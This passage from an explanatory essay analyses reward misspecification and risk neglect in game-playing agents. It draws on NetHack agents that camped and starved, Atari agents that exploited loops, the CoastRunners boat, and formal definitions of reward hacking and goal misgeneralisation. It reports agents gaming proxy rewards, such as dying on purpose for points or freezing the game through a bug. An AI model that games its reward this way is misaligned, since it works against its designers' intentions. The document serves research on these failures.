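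Hambro and colleagues think that staying on the top levels probably contributed to these deaths. In AutoAscend's case, a rule about prayer also contributed. The program ate fresh corpses when it could find safe ones, then rations from its pack, and prayed as a last resort, though never within 500 turns of its previous prayer. It waited to pray until the character was already fainting. Its characters fainted from hunger in 93% of games, so the team had accepted fainting as routine, along with the risk that something would attack before the prayer.

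A hungry character is in as much danger as one facing a troll, but hunger kills more slowly, often too late to affect a team's rank in the challenge. The teams were careful about fights because a death at turn 300 could leave a game below the median score, whereas a character that passed the median at turn 5,000 and starved at turn 8,000 did not hurt the team's rank.

### Who decided to stay upstairs

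Published explanations differ on why the programs stayed put. Hambro and colleagues, who organised the challenge, describe it as an intentional restriction that protected weak characters from dangerous monsters. Dharna and colleagues, looking back at the challenge in 2026, write that many high-scoring agents learned to "camp" on early levels and kill monsters repeatedly because score was the feedback they received.

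The organisers' account fits the entries better. Hand-written programs took the top three places overall. They had no reward function and no training, so if they lingered on the early levels, it was because a programmer had written that behaviour in. RAPH, the best entry in the neural track, used its trained network only when a hostile monster was nearby. Hand-written rules handled exploration, including whether to take the stairs. Some of the other neural entries may well have learned to stay on the early levels, since their networks controlled the whole game.

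RAPH's network played boldly when it was in control. Moves and close-quarters attacks made up 66% of its actions, and ranged attacks another 21.6%. It engraved "Elbereth", a word that keeps many weaker monsters away, 0.3% of the time and prayed 0.1% of the time. These low figures don't prove that the agent was reckless, because a character that prays too often angers its god, but they give no sign that learning from the score had made it timid.

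Agents that did learn from the score, over whole games, have mostly descended deeper into the dungeon. Küttler's monks did so in 2020, and in September 2026 Cupiał and colleagues found that both of their language models also went deeper as training progressed. Agents that could call on ready-made skills such as exploring or fighting gained 7.2 times as much depth as agents that chose every keystroke. The step limits on their games may have encouraged the descent, since a character has little to gain from patience when the game ends after 5,000 steps.

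So the challenge is weak evidence that training on score makes an agent camp. It is much better evidence that people will optimise a ranking at the expense of the goal, because the entrants knew that the aim was to ascend and still designed their programs to rank well. Hambro and colleagues concede in their conclusions that many teams pursued score at the expense of getting further into the dungeon, and suggest that a future contest might do better to count achievements along the way.

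### Measuring progress by who goes on to win

Three years later, *BALROG* (2024) addressed the problem in a benchmark that tests language models on a collection of games. For NetHack, it replaces the score with a measure of progress based on records of human play. For each dungeon level and each experience level, it calculates how likely a human player who had got that far was to go on and win. An agent's progress depends on the highest levels it reached, so progress of 2% means roughly that a person who had come as far would win one game in fifty.

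By this measure, the best model of 2024, OpenAI's o1-preview, averaged 1.57% over five games, and most of the others scored zero or close to it. The best single game, played by Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, ended on dungeon level 3 with a character at experience level 4.

The measure avoids the worst faults of the score. An agent can't raise it by killing newts on the first level for ten thousand turns, because a character gains little experience from weak monsters. But it records the deepest level reached, regardless of whether the character survived the visit. Most people who reach dungeon level 10 arrive with armour, an escape plan and a decent number of hit points, and their chances of winning reflect that. An agent that runs down nine staircases and dies at the bottom gets the same credit for depth. The measure works well enough for evaluating agents that aren't trained to maximise it, but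 using it as a reward would encourage them to rush downward.

Cupiał and colleagues used BALROG's progress measure for evaluation, not as a training reward. Before any training, they also compared how 14 language models played with and without the ready-made skills. The skills raised the average score from 84 to 318, progress from 0.69% to 1.98% and the deepest level from 1.19 to 2.88. All three measures rose together, as they would for a human beginner. An agent has to play fairly well before it can choose between points and progress, and most of these models did not play that well.

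### Language models that win, and how the others die

An agent can camp on the early levels and starve there even when it isn't rewarded for score. *Playing NetHack with LLMs* (2024) tested an agent built on GPT-4, always with a Valkyrie. In one version, the researchers only told it to win. In another, they gave it advice, including an instruction to stay on the first two dungeon levels. The advised agent often lived longer. It ate fresh corpses, prayed when it was hungry or badly hurt, and gained experience safely by fighting the new monsters that occasionally appeared on the upper levels. It also frequently starved, because those monsters didn't leave enough corpses to eat. The researchers had written the restriction into the prompt by hand, much as the challenge teams had written it into their code, and characters starved in both cases.

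More capable models score higher, and some of them learn from their deaths. Singh, Bakhtin and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Plasticity*, had six models play ten new games of NetHack in each round. The models' networks stayed fixed, but between rounds each model reviewed its games and revised a store of notes, rules and small programs for use in later games. The table gives the average score in the earliest and latest of the 41 rounds.

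| Model | Rounds 0–2 | Rounds 36–40 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 2,000 | about 6,000 |
| Claude Opus 5 | about 1,500 | about 1,900 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | about 680 | about 800 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | about 700 | about 730 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | about 570 | about 420 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | about 210 | about 120 |

Only Claude Opus 5.5 improved by much, and two models got worse. The figure of 6,000 is an average, which a few excellent games can raise far above the median, so it may not be comparable to AutoAscend's 5,300.

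In round 1, Opus 5.5's character died with 576 points while praying, a kind of failure that no reward function would have prevented. The model had recognised the danger and chosen a reasonable remedy, since prayer can rescue a dying character, but it had entered the prayer as raw keystrokes. Afterwards it added a rule to pray only through a control program it had written. In a game from round 10, the prayer healed the character, and the score reached 25,822. Singh and colleagues do not count that game as a win, although its score is more than twice the minimum for a winning game.

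By then a language model had already won NetHack. Kenny (2026), in *An LLM Beat NetHack*, describes how OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ascended on 21 September 2026, playing a dwarven Valkyrie on a public server. The winning game took 37,140 turns and was the model's third attempt. Astra had written the software that connected it to the game, and it could consult outside material, including NetHack's source code. Kenny knew of no earlier win by a language model. The game interested him because a model can explain how to handle a monster and then fail to apply that knowledge when the monster appears.

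Astra's success shows that a machine with the right goal and enough skill could get from 30,000 points to the Amulet, which no entrant in 2021 came close to doing. It can't show that agents trained on score have become more careful, because Astra's task was to win and its points were a by-product.

Ryan and colleagues are less impressed by the wins of bots and language models so far, which they describe as narrow escapes, with lucky dungeons and roles that suit beginners. They count only two bot victories before 2020, both in an older version of the game. One, SWAGGINZZZ, removed most of the danger by predicting the game's random numbers, a trick that NetHack's developers soon blocked.

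Their own company, Antithesis, makes software that tests other programs by searching through their possible states. In November 2026 they reported that it could find a path to victory within five minutes in nearly 80% of NetHack dungeons. The median successful search took under two minutes. The search can try many continuations of the same game, so when a character dies, it continues from another branch. Like the Q\*bert agent, it loses almost nothing from a death. It still ends with a living character and the Amulet, because only a win counts as success.

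### Reckless or timid

An agent playing a new Tourist, one of NetHack's weakest characters, should go down the first staircase at once if it is trained on gains in score with a short horizon, because it gets the points for a new level immediately and keeps them even if it dies. BALROG's measure of progress would also favour going down at once if it were used as a reward. A team in the 2021 challenge was better off keeping the Tourist upstairs until it had passed the median score, and then quitting. A player who wants to ascend, which means winning the game, would look for food and armour before going down.

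The staircase is equally dangerous in all these cases. Whether a proxy makes an agent reckless or timid depends on which events earn points and whether death can take those points away. It also depends on whether evaluators compare agents by mean score, median score or number of wins.

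## Bad reward or bad learning: when risk neglect is reward misspecification

OpenAI blamed the circling boat in CoastRunners on a faulty reward function. Saunders and colleagues instead described the Road Runner agents' habit of dying to replay part of the first level as a local optimum, meaning a policy that small changes only make worse, although some quite different policy would score more. If both explanations are right, a better learner will stop dying in Road Runner under the same reward. In CoastRunners, it will circle the lagoon even more efficiently, so the designer has to change what earns reward.

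### From score to recklessness

The usual case against score rewards has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The designer wants the agent to survive or to win.
2. The score ranks some reckless policy above a safe one.
3. Training finds policies that the score ranks highly.
4. Therefore the trained agent is reckless.

The conclusion doesn't quite follow. Suppose a reckless policy averages 500 points, a timid policy that hides in a corner averages 100, and a skilful, careful policy averages 900. The score ranks the reckless policy above the timid one, but training that finds the highest-scoring policy will produce the careful one. The argument works only if a reckless policy outscores every safe policy.

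The premise about training was also too optimistic for the Atari agents of a few years ago. Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, compared agents with human world records. On the usual scale, where random play is 0% and an ordinary human player is 100%, the median world record was 4,400%, while Rainbow, then a leading agent, had a median of about 200%. Two years later, *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) still counted at least 35 games out of 57 in which no leading agent had beaten the human record. So in most games, much higher-scoring policies existed that training had not found. An agent that far from the maximum may be reckless for reasons that have little to do with how the score ranks policies.

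### When optimising a proxy can do harm

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the premise about ranking a formal version. Write *J*(π) for the average return of a policy π. A proxy reward and a true reward are hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi').$$

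Switching from π to π′ then raises the proxy while making the outcome worse for the designer.

Their example is a robot whose owner wants it to clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and values each room at 1. If the reward counts only the attic and the bedroom, a choice of rooms that earns more reward is never worse for the owner. If it counts only the attic, cleaning the attic alone earns more than cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen, although the owner would prefer the two rooms. Roughly, a designer can leave things out of the reward as long as together they matter no more than any single thing that stays in. A score that omits death fails this condition when the designer wants the agent to survive, because losing the game matters more than hitting any one target.

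The robot in this example either cleans a room or doesn't, but if the agent may also act at random, almost every proxy is hackable. Suppose score and survival rank three policies in the same order. A careful policy averages 100 points and survives 90% of games, a middling one averages 60 points and survives 50%, and a hopeless one scores nothing and always dies. An agent that plays the careful policy in 58% of its games and the hopeless one in the rest averages 58 points and survives 52% of games. Switching from this mixture to the middling policy raises the score but lowers survival, so the pair is hackable. Skalse and colleagues prove that when all random policies are allowed, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant.

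By this standard, practically any game score is hackable when the aim is survival. The premise about ranking is therefore nearly always true, but it is little help in judging a particular game, because a score counts as hackable if a harmful switch exists anywhere among all possible policies, and training may never come near it. Skalse and colleagues concede that the definition is conservative. They chose it partly because nobody can predict where training will end up. Not every known case of reward hacking is the best behaviour under its proxy, and a better optimiser can suddenly find something new.

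### Wrong weights, wrong concept, wrong scope

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) sorted faulty proxies into three classes in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They illustrate the classes with road traffic in a city that wants short commutes and, to save fuel, little hard acceleration.

- **Wrong weights:** the reward covers both aims but counts acceleration for too little.
- **Wrong concept:** the reward measures the average speed of vehicles in place of commuting time. (Pan and colleagues call this an ontological misspecification.)
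- **Wrong scope:** the reward measures traffic only on highways, so congestion can move to local streets.

When the designer wants the agent to win, a score that omits death is a wrong-concept error, because points and victory are different quantities. Pan and colleagues similarly classified an epidemic-management reward that ignored political costs. If the designer wants both points and survival, one could equally call the omission a wrong-weight error, with death weighted at zero.

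Atari training can also have the other faults. Reward clipping gives targets the wrong weights. A discount factor that gives almost no weight to anything more than a few seconds away is a fault of scope, because the reward then covers too short a stretch of the game.

Pan and colleagues trained agents of different sizes on nine faulty proxies in four environments. With five of the proxies, the more capable agents did worse by the true reward, and in four of those cases the drop was sudden. In one traffic simulation, the agent controlled a car joining a highway and was rewarded for average speed. Agents with small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars slightly. Agents with larger networks stopped the car on the ramp permanently. This raised the average speed but also the average commute time, because the passengers in the stopped car never arrived.

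Their tests included the reverse of the usual problem. In the Atari game Riverraid, where the player flies a plane over a river and shoots enemies, the true reward was the score, and the proxy rewarded agents for staying alive and shooting as little as possible. Larger networks flew better, lived longer and scored more, because the game also gives points for passing checkpoints. Survival was therefore a decent proxy for score, although some agents found a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level, where nothing could hit it.

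These results make the premise about training more plausible for strong agents than for weak ones. As learning improves, agents should have fewer failures caused by poor learning and more caused by a bad reward. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) likewise argue in *Specification gaming* that a poor algorithm may miss a loophole that a very good one finds.

### Which policy scores more?

Knox and colleagues suggest checking for a suspected loophole by taking a recorded run that contains the unwanted behaviour, changing it as little as possible to remove that behaviour, and comparing the returns of the two versions. If the original has the higher return, the reward function probably encourages the behaviour.

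A game's designer can compare the average score of the intended policy, played well, with that of the reckless policy the agent learned. If the intended policy scores less, the reward is at fault. If it scores more, learning is at fault, because the agent failed to find a higher-scoring policy.

Discounting complicates this comparison, because an agent may learn well from discounted rewards and still score fewer points than it could. The designer therefore has to make the comparison twice, once with the raw score and once with the discounted return used in training.

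Suppose an agent has one life and 2,000 decisions left, a little over two minutes of play. Safe play earns 0.1 points per decision, or 200 points, but with γ = 0.99 those points have a discounted value of only 10. The agent can also make a move that earns a prize immediately and ends the game. Suppose it makes this move, but the designer wanted it to survive.

| Prize for the fatal move | Raw score, safe play against fatal move | Discounted return, safe play against fatal move | What is at fault |
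|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 200 against 5 | 10 against 5 | learning |
| 12 | 200 against 12 | 10 against 12 | the short horizon |
| 300 | 200 against 300 | 10 against 300 | the score |

In every row, an observer sees the agent kill itself for points. With a prize of 5, more or better training should fix this. With a prize of 12, better training at the same discount factor only reinforces that choice, but raising γ to 0.999 increases the value of safe play to about 86, which makes survival the better option. With a prize of 300, neither better training nor the higher γ helps.

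CoastRunners resembles the last row because the intended policy, finishing the race normally, has a lower raw score than the agent's loop. Krakovna and colleagues describe the targets as a shaping reward, an extra reward that guides a learner along the track, which in this case changed the best policy to going in circles.

It is harder to tell whether the reward or the learning is at fault in Road Runner. Saunders and colleagues explain that the agent earns more by killing itself to repeat part of Level 1 than by going on to Level 2, because Level 2 takes a long time to master. Suppose the repeat is worth 2,000 points, a beginner earns 500 on Level 2, and a skilled player earns 20,000 there and beyond. A beginner that stops killing itself loses 1,500 points a game at first. It would gain only after much practice on Level 2, which it avoids by dying. The intended policy scores more when played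 well, which suggests that the fault lies in the learning.

That diagnosis rests largely on their judgement that no human gamer would stay stuck this way. The other two sources probably contributed. Losing a life deducts no points, and Saunders and colleagues trained with a discount factor of 0.99, so most of the points a skilled player could earn on later levels had almost no weight when the agent chose to die.

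Researchers don't always distinguish bad rewards from bad learning in the same way. Pan and colleagues list Kangaroo, Elevator Action and Bank Heist as examples of reward hacking, citing Toromanoff and colleagues, who had seen agents in these games repeat a loop for small rewards. But they also call the loops sub-optimal. If a different policy would earn more of the same reward, the agents were failing to maximise the reward more than exploiting it. Clipping makes these cases harder to classify, because many small rewards can add up to more than a few large ones when each counts as 1. A loop that is a poor policy by the raw score can therefore be a good one by the clipped reward that the agent received.

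Papers often leave out the returns needed for this comparison. Knox and colleagues closely examined eight papers on self-driving cars that added shaping rewards, and only three of them reported the return of the trained policies. The others gave measures such as success rates, which can show readers that a car crashed often, but not whether the reward favored crashing or the car had learned badly.

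### A correct reward and the wrong goal

An agent can also learn well from a correct reward and then pursue something else in a new setting. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this in CoinRun, a platform game in which the player starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 points for reaching the coin.

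During training, the coin was always at the far right of the level, and the agents learned to reach it reliably. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level, avoiding obstacles as skilfully as before. They had learned to go right, which in training had always led to the coin. Langosco and colleagues use the term goal misgeneralisation for cases where an agent in a changed environment still acts capably but earns little reward, because it behaves as if it had a different goal. They distinguish this from a failure of capability, in which the agent dies or gets stuck.

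The reward function in CoinRun was correct, so a larger reward for the coin wouldn't have helped. But placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels made agents go for it far more often in the test.

Goal misgeneralisation could also make an agent neglect danger. Suppose an agent is rewarded only for surviving and trains in levels where the safe ground is always on the right. In a new level with a pit on the right, it might run into the pit, and a death penalty in the old levels would not have taught it to avoid this. But goal misgeneralisation doesn't explain the boat in CoastRunners or the deaths in Road Runner, because those agents misbehaved in the same games they had trained on.

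If the designer compares scores only in the new setting, goal misgeneralisation looks like ordinary bad learning, because the intended policy scores higher than the agent's in both cases. The designer can tell them apart by also checking the training levels, where a CoinRun agent does well and a bad learner doesn't.

### Measuring how much risk a reward function tolerates

Comparing two policies shows which one a reward favours, but not how bad the odds would have to become before the preference changed. The indifference test of Knox and colleagues, introduced earlier alongside break-even risk, supplies that number. Writing *G* for the return of each outcome, it finds the chance *p* of reaching the destination, rather than crashing halfway, at which driving is exactly as good as staying parked:

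$$G_{\text{parked}} = p\,G_{\text{success}} + (1-p)\,G_{\text{crash}}.$$

The largest crash risk that the reward tolerates is then 1 − *p*.

One of the nine published rewards they tested gives a car +1 for crossing an intersection, −10 for a collision and −0.01 for every 0.2 seconds. A car that crosses in four seconds earns 0.8. One that waits until the 20-second limit gets −1, and one that crashes halfway gets −10.1. The equation gives *p* = 9.1/10.9, or about 0.83, so driving scores better than waiting as long as the car crashes in fewer than one attempt in six. Over a route of about 20 metres, that crash rate is equivalent to one collision every 110 metres.

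The strictest reward gives about −2,300 for a crash at typical speed. Knox and colleagues print a smaller crash penalty in their worked calculation, but only the larger one yields their result. An agent maximizing this reward would still accept a crash on 3.8% of 40-metre trips, or one per kilometre, partly because waiting for two minutes gives −120. Knox and colleagues compare this with a drunk teenage driver, who has a collision about every 2,000 kilometres.

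The test gives no such figure for the seven rewards that favour crashing halfway over staying parked. In one of them, each metre of progress earns 1 and total collision damage subtracts 0.00002. The racing-game reward is based on speed along the track. A full lap earns about 1,066,000, a crash halfway earns 533,000, and standing still earns nothing. This reward is the closest of the nine to a game score, and a crash loses the driver only the reward from the rest of the lap.

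A car trained with a reward that fails the test won't necessarily crash this often, because avoiding a collision still earns more than having one, and a good learner may find a way to drive safely. The tolerated risk is an upper limit, and it matters most when safe driving is slow or hard to learn. If the penalty is much larger, an unskilled agent may learn never to move. To prevent this, Knox and colleagues say designers can start from a competent policy, or keep the penalty low early in training and then raise it to its proper level.

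Applying the test to a game score requires counting the points the agent will earn after each outcome. Suppose an agent can finish a level now for 500 points and will earn 5,000 more on later levels. If it hunts for bonuses first, it gains an extra 400 points if it gets out in time, but otherwise dies with 200. The sure outcome is worth 5,500, the successful hunt 5,900 and the failed one 200, so *p* is 5,300/5,700, and hunting gives a higher expected score whenever the risk of death is below about 7%.

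No further points follow the last level of the game, so the three outcomes are worth 500, 900 and 200, *p* falls to 300/700, and the tolerated risk rises to 57%. A player who wants to complete the game would take the least risk here, one step from winning. If later levels lie far beyond the agent's horizon, the tolerated risk is close to 57% on every level.

Police statistics don't cover video games, so the comparison needs data from players on how much risk people accept. A designer could ask players what odds they would accept, or count how often they die while hunting for bonuses in recorded games.

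### If points are what the designer wants

Many researchers who train Atari agents would deny that they want their agents to survive. As Saunders and colleagues put it, they don't care if their agents die millions of times while mastering a game. Krakovna and colleagues accept that when Atari is a benchmark for learning algorithms, it doesn't matter whether an agent succeeds through a loophole. Some benchmark designers even want agents to train without information about deaths. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* and Toromanoff and colleagues both oppose ending a training episode whenever the agent loses a life, because this builds in game-specific knowledge and gives the agent an unfair advantage.

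They are right that the reward is not misspecified when researchers want only a high score. Misspecification is a mismatch between a reward and an intention, so the same score can be a correct reward for one project and a bad one for another. OpenAI's researchers had assumed that the score in CoastRunners would reflect finishing the race, and the organisers of the NetHack Challenge wanted a program that could win, so in both cases the score did not match the intention. Even when only points matter, an agent that dies early and misses most of the points it could have earned has done badly, because of poor learning or a short horizon.

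Good human players also sacrifice lives for points. A player with three lives in reserve may sensibly give one up for a large bonus, so the same choice by an agent is not evidence of a bad reward. It is more useful to compare how often people and agents make this trade.

Toromanoff and colleagues note that players set their Atari records over several hours of play. A player on the last life with three hours left, scoring at the same rate as the agent in the table (0.1 points per decision at fifteen decisions a second), would earn another 16,200 points by surviving. A gain of one point therefore justifies a risk of death of up to 0.006%. Score is the only objective for both, but an agent with a discount factor of 0.99 accepts a 10% risk for the same point, about 1,600 times as much.

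## Death penalties, shortened episodes and reward shaping

The most direct way to make an agent more careful is to change its training signal. A designer can reward the agent for keeping away from danger, subtract points when it dies, or end the training episode whenever it loses a life. Some of these changes only help the agent learn faster, while others change which policy is best. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved a theorem that helps designers distinguish the two kinds.

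### Shaping that keeps the best policy

Reward shaping means adding extra rewards to guide a learner, and it easily goes wrong. Klassen's lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016) give the example of a bicycle that loses 1 point per move and earns 100 for reaching a goal. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 points for every move towards the goal. A move forward now earns 2 points and a move back loses 1, so the bicycle can go forward and back indefinitely, gaining a point each time. Randløv and Alstrøm had run into this problem in 1998, when they rewarded a simulated bicycle for driving towards a goal but didn't punish it for driving away. It rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

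To prevent such loops, Ng and colleagues give every state *s* a number Φ(*s*), called its potential, and base the extra reward for moving from *s* to *s′* on the change in potential:

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Suppose the bicycle's potential rises by 3 with each move towards the goal, and there is no discounting. A move forward still earns 2 points, but a move back now loses 4. The round trip loses 2 points, as it did before the designer added the shaping reward.

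The same cancellation happens over a whole episode. If the agent passes through the states *s*₀, *s*₁ and so on up to *s*_N, the extra rewards add up to

$$\sum_{i=0}^{N-1}\gamma^i\big(\gamma\Phi(s_{i+1})-\Phi(s_i)\big) = \gamma^N\Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0).$$

Each potential between the first and the last appears in the sum once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these cancel and only the first and last potentials remain. The agent can't influence the first, Φ(*s*₀), because it has already started there. If the potential of the final state is zero, shaping therefore lowers the return of every policy by the same amount and doesn't change how the policies rank.

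Reward shaping can change which ending an agent prefers if the final states have nonzero potentials. In *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, Grześ (2017) gives an example in which an agent chooses between two ways to end an episode. One earns nothing and leads to a state with a potential of 1,000. The other earns 100 points and leads to a state with a potential of 10. After shaping, the first is worth 1,000γ and the second 100 + 10γ, so the agent prefers the ending that earns nothing whenever γ is above about 0.1. Grześ prevents this by setting the potential to zero at whatever state the episode stops in, even if it stops only because time has run out.

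This mistake can make an agent prefer dying to playing on. Suppose a designer gives every state, including the game-over screen, a potential of 50. For the agent from earlier sections, with γ = 0.99 and a future worth *V* = 10 points, shaping then adds 0.99 × 50 − 50 = −0.5 to the reward for each decision. If the agent plays on forever, these penalties add up to −50 after discounting, which lowers its total from 10 to −40. If it dies at once, its total is −0.5, so dying gives it the higher return.

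With a potential of zero at game over, shaping subtracts the full 50 points at the fatal step. It also subtracts half a point per decision while the agent is alive, which adds up to 50 points if it never dies. Living is then worth −40 and dying −50. The difference is still 10 points, so despite the apparent death penalty, gaining one point still justifies a 10% risk of death.

Potential-based shaping therefore can't fix a score whose best policy is reckless. It can't correct a short horizon either, because it preserves the best policy for whatever discount factor the designer chose. It can help only when the agent is learning badly, for example when it dies for 5 points even though safe play would earn more with or without discounting.

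Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proves that a learner with shaping rewards makes the same updates as a learner without them whose initial value estimates already include the potential. Giving states near the coyote in Road Runner a low potential therefore amounts to starting the agent with low value estimates for those states. The agent might avoid some early deaths as a result, but experience then corrects the estimates, and an agent that learns well ends up exactly as cautious as it would have been with the score as its only reward.

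Klassen notes that the ideal potential would be the value of each state under the best policy, which would make the rest of the learning easy. Designers don't know that value, so they estimate it. In one of the original test problems, an agent crosses a grid, losing 1 point per step, and its moves go in the intended direction about 80% of the time. Dividing the distance to the goal by 0.8 gives roughly the number of steps still needed, and the potential is the negative of that number.

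Reward clipping can undo the guarantee. Suppose the potential rises by 1 on each of five steps and then falls by 5 in a single step. Ignoring discounting, the extra rewards cancel. If the software clips them to between −1 and 1, the agent gains 5 on the way up and loses only 1 on the way down, so it can once more gain reward by going round in circles.

### Subtracting points for a death

In the theorem's terms, a fixed death penalty of *c* points is a potential that is −*c*/γ at game over and zero everywhere else. The penalty is effective because it violates the condition on the final state. Returns no longer shift by the same amount for every policy, because the penalty lowers them only for policies under which the agent dies.

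The previous section described an agent that could make a fatal move for an immediate prize, or play safely for a discounted return of 10. Safe play becomes the better choice if the penalty for dying exceeds 2 points when the prize is 12, or 290 points when the prize is 300. Potential-based shaping that meets the theorem's conditions would not change the agent's decision in either case.

Such penalties still appear in recent work. In *Beyond The Rainbow*, Clark, Towers and colleagues (2025) trained agents to play three Nintendo Wii games, with rewards written for each game. The Super Mario Galaxy agent earned rewards for progress through the final level, gained 1 for an extra life and lost 1 for dying. The Mortal Kombat agent, playing a fighting game, lost 10 for running out of health and gained 10 for beating the fifteenth and last opponent. Both agents learned to complete their tasks.

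It is hard to know how much of this success came from the penalties, since Clark and colleagues don't report training without them. Their other rewards also favoured survival, because a dead fighter can't earn anything from the remaining opponents. They also used a discount factor of 0.997, which gives a horizon of about 333 decisions, compared with 100 for the more common 0.99. They chose it because a lower discount factor can change the best policy so much that even a perfect learner would miss some of the available reward.

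### Ending the episode at each lost life

Atari researchers have mostly ended the training episode at each lost life, which needs no penalty. Besides making a death count for more, as described earlier, this makes the danger easier to learn. Suppose playing on is worth 10 points and starting a new life is worth 9. To learn that a fatal move is a mistake, the network has to detect a 1-point difference between two large and uncertain estimates. If the software records the death as final, the difference is 10 points. Roderick and colleagues show something similar in Breakout. Their networks gave nearly the same value to every action when the ball was far away, but the values were much further apart when only a move to the left could save the ball.

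*Gymnasium* (2024), which describes a standard interface between learning programs and their environments, distinguishes two ways an episode can end. Termination means the agent has reached a terminal state, so the value afterwards is zero. Truncation means something outside the task, such as a time limit, has interrupted the episode, and the agent should learn as if it would have continued. If a car race stops after a fixed number of laps, a termination signal teaches the agent to plan for exactly that many laps, while a truncation signal teaches it to drive as if the race went on. Recording a lost life as a termination misdescribes the game whenever the player has lives left, but researchers do it because it makes agents more careful.

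Roderick and colleagues measured the effect by training deep Q-networks with and without the extra endings, for 50 million steps each. In Breakout, the network trained with them improved much faster. The other network reached similar scores about halfway through training, but with much higher variance. In Seaquest, a submarine game with longer episodes and many more moving objects, the network trained with the extra endings did significantly better throughout. Roderick and colleagues conclude that the method was essential to the published performance of deep Q-learning, although the original paper had hardly discussed it. They tested two games and measured scores rather than deaths.

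Ending an episode whenever the agent loses a life also raises two theoretical problems. First, the starting position of each new episode depends on how well the agent played the last one. In Breakout, for example, an agent that has broken most of the bricks before dropping the ball begins its next life facing an almost empty wall. Second, the method needs a signal that a life has been lost, which robots and more open-ended games may not provide.

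Other researchers object that the agent never learns what really follows a lost life. Machado and colleagues trace this objection to *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016), as do Castro, Moitra and colleagues in *Dopamine* (2018). An agent with lives to spare may do well to risk one. In the example above, where a death actually loses the agent 1 point, a prize of 3 points is worth taking whatever the risk of death. An agent that treats a death as a 10-point loss will pass up the same prize whenever the risk is above 30%, and it will score less.

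This objection matters to researchers who compare learning algorithms by score, but refusing such gambles is the purpose of the method for someone who wants the agent to stay alive. Machado and colleagues concede that agents often struggle to learn the significance of a lost life if episodes end only at game over. They still recommend this setup, partly because lost lives are game-specific information and partly because they doubt that the extra signal helps much.

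Dopamine, a software framework for reinforcement learning, follows this advice by default. The published versions of the four agents it reproduces all ended episodes at each lost life. Castro and colleagues trained agents both ways and averaged five runs of each. The choice could change the reported performance dramatically, although less so for the original deep Q-network than for its successors. They found that ending episodes at each lost life improved scores in some of the simpler games. Roderick and colleagues had seen the larger benefit in Seaquest, the more complex of their two games, but Seaquest may still be simple compared with a game such as Montezuma's Revenge.

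Some researchers have hidden these signals because they are so informative. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), agents learned from people's judgements of short clips of play. The experimenters hid lost lives and the ends of games from the agents, so each agent experienced one continuous episode. They called these signals a "subtle source of supervision" that could confound the results, since an agent might learn to stay alive without the human judges' help. Burda and colleagues removed the end-of-episode signal from their curiosity experiments and likewise warn that it can leak information about the true reward.

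Researchers still treat lost lives differently, so readers have to check how agents were trained before comparing their scores. *The Curse of Diversity in Ensemble-Based Exploration* (2024) ended episodes only at game over, then repeated some experiments with episodes ending at each lost life. Clark and colleagues left information about lives out of their Atari training. After adding it in three games as a test, they concluded that scores with and without it are not comparable.

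### Why a huge penalty may not stop the deaths

Ending the episode at death only takes away the agent's expected future points, but a penalty can exceed them, so a designer might expect a large enough penalty to prevent all deaths. Saunders and colleagues tested penalties in three Atari games as a comparison for their own method, in which a human blocks dangerous actions. Blocking reduced deaths in Road Runner, the hardest of the three games, but did not eliminate them.

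For the comparison, the agent first trained under human protection, then was free to make fatal mistakes but lost points for each one. In Road Runner, the penalty was 15,000 larger than the best return the agent had achieved without supervision. In Pong, where the "catastrophe" was moving the paddle into a forbidden zone near the bottom of the screen, the penalty was 46 larger than the best return. No agent could gain overall by causing a catastrophe on purpose. The penalised agents had far fewer catastrophes than agents without supervision, but the rate did not appear to be falling to zero in any of the games.

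Even a large penalty leaves some gambles worthwhile, as the earlier table of penalties shows, and this might explain some of these failures. The third game, Space Invaders, was also a weaker test because reward clipping made the penalty for the forbidden act, shooting the agent's own shields, only as large as the reward for hitting one invader.

In Pong, Saunders and colleagues found a different cause, called catastrophic forgetting. A neural network stores everything it has learned in the same set of connections, so training it on new data can damage what it learned from old data. Once an agent has learned to avoid a danger, its recent experience is almost all safe play. Each update makes the network slightly better at safe play but may also shift its response to the danger. No new experience corrects that shift until the agent makes the fatal mistake again, receives the penalty and relearns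 to avoid the danger.

To test this explanation, the researchers took an agent that had mastered Pong and counted how often it tried to enter the forbidden zone, with its blocker still stopping every attempt. They either let the agent keep learning or froze its network, and had it either pick actions at random according to the network's probabilities or always take the most probable one. The table gives the attempts per episode.

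| How the agent picks actions | Still learning | Network frozen |
|---|---|---|
| At random, by the network's probabilities | 0.012 | 0.003 |
| Always the most probable action | 0.079 | 0 |

Removing random choice while the agent was still learning raised the rate more than sixfold, which suggests that random choice was not the cause. Freezing the network lowered the rate in both cases. In an agent that had already mastered the game, the probability the network assigned to a forbidden move kept drifting between one in a billion and three in ten.

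The experiment is good evidence that forgetting caused the trouble in Pong, but Saunders and colleagues didn't repeat it in Road Runner. There the penalised agent sometimes got stuck in a policy that killed it quickly and led to huge losses, which looks more like a general collapse in learning.

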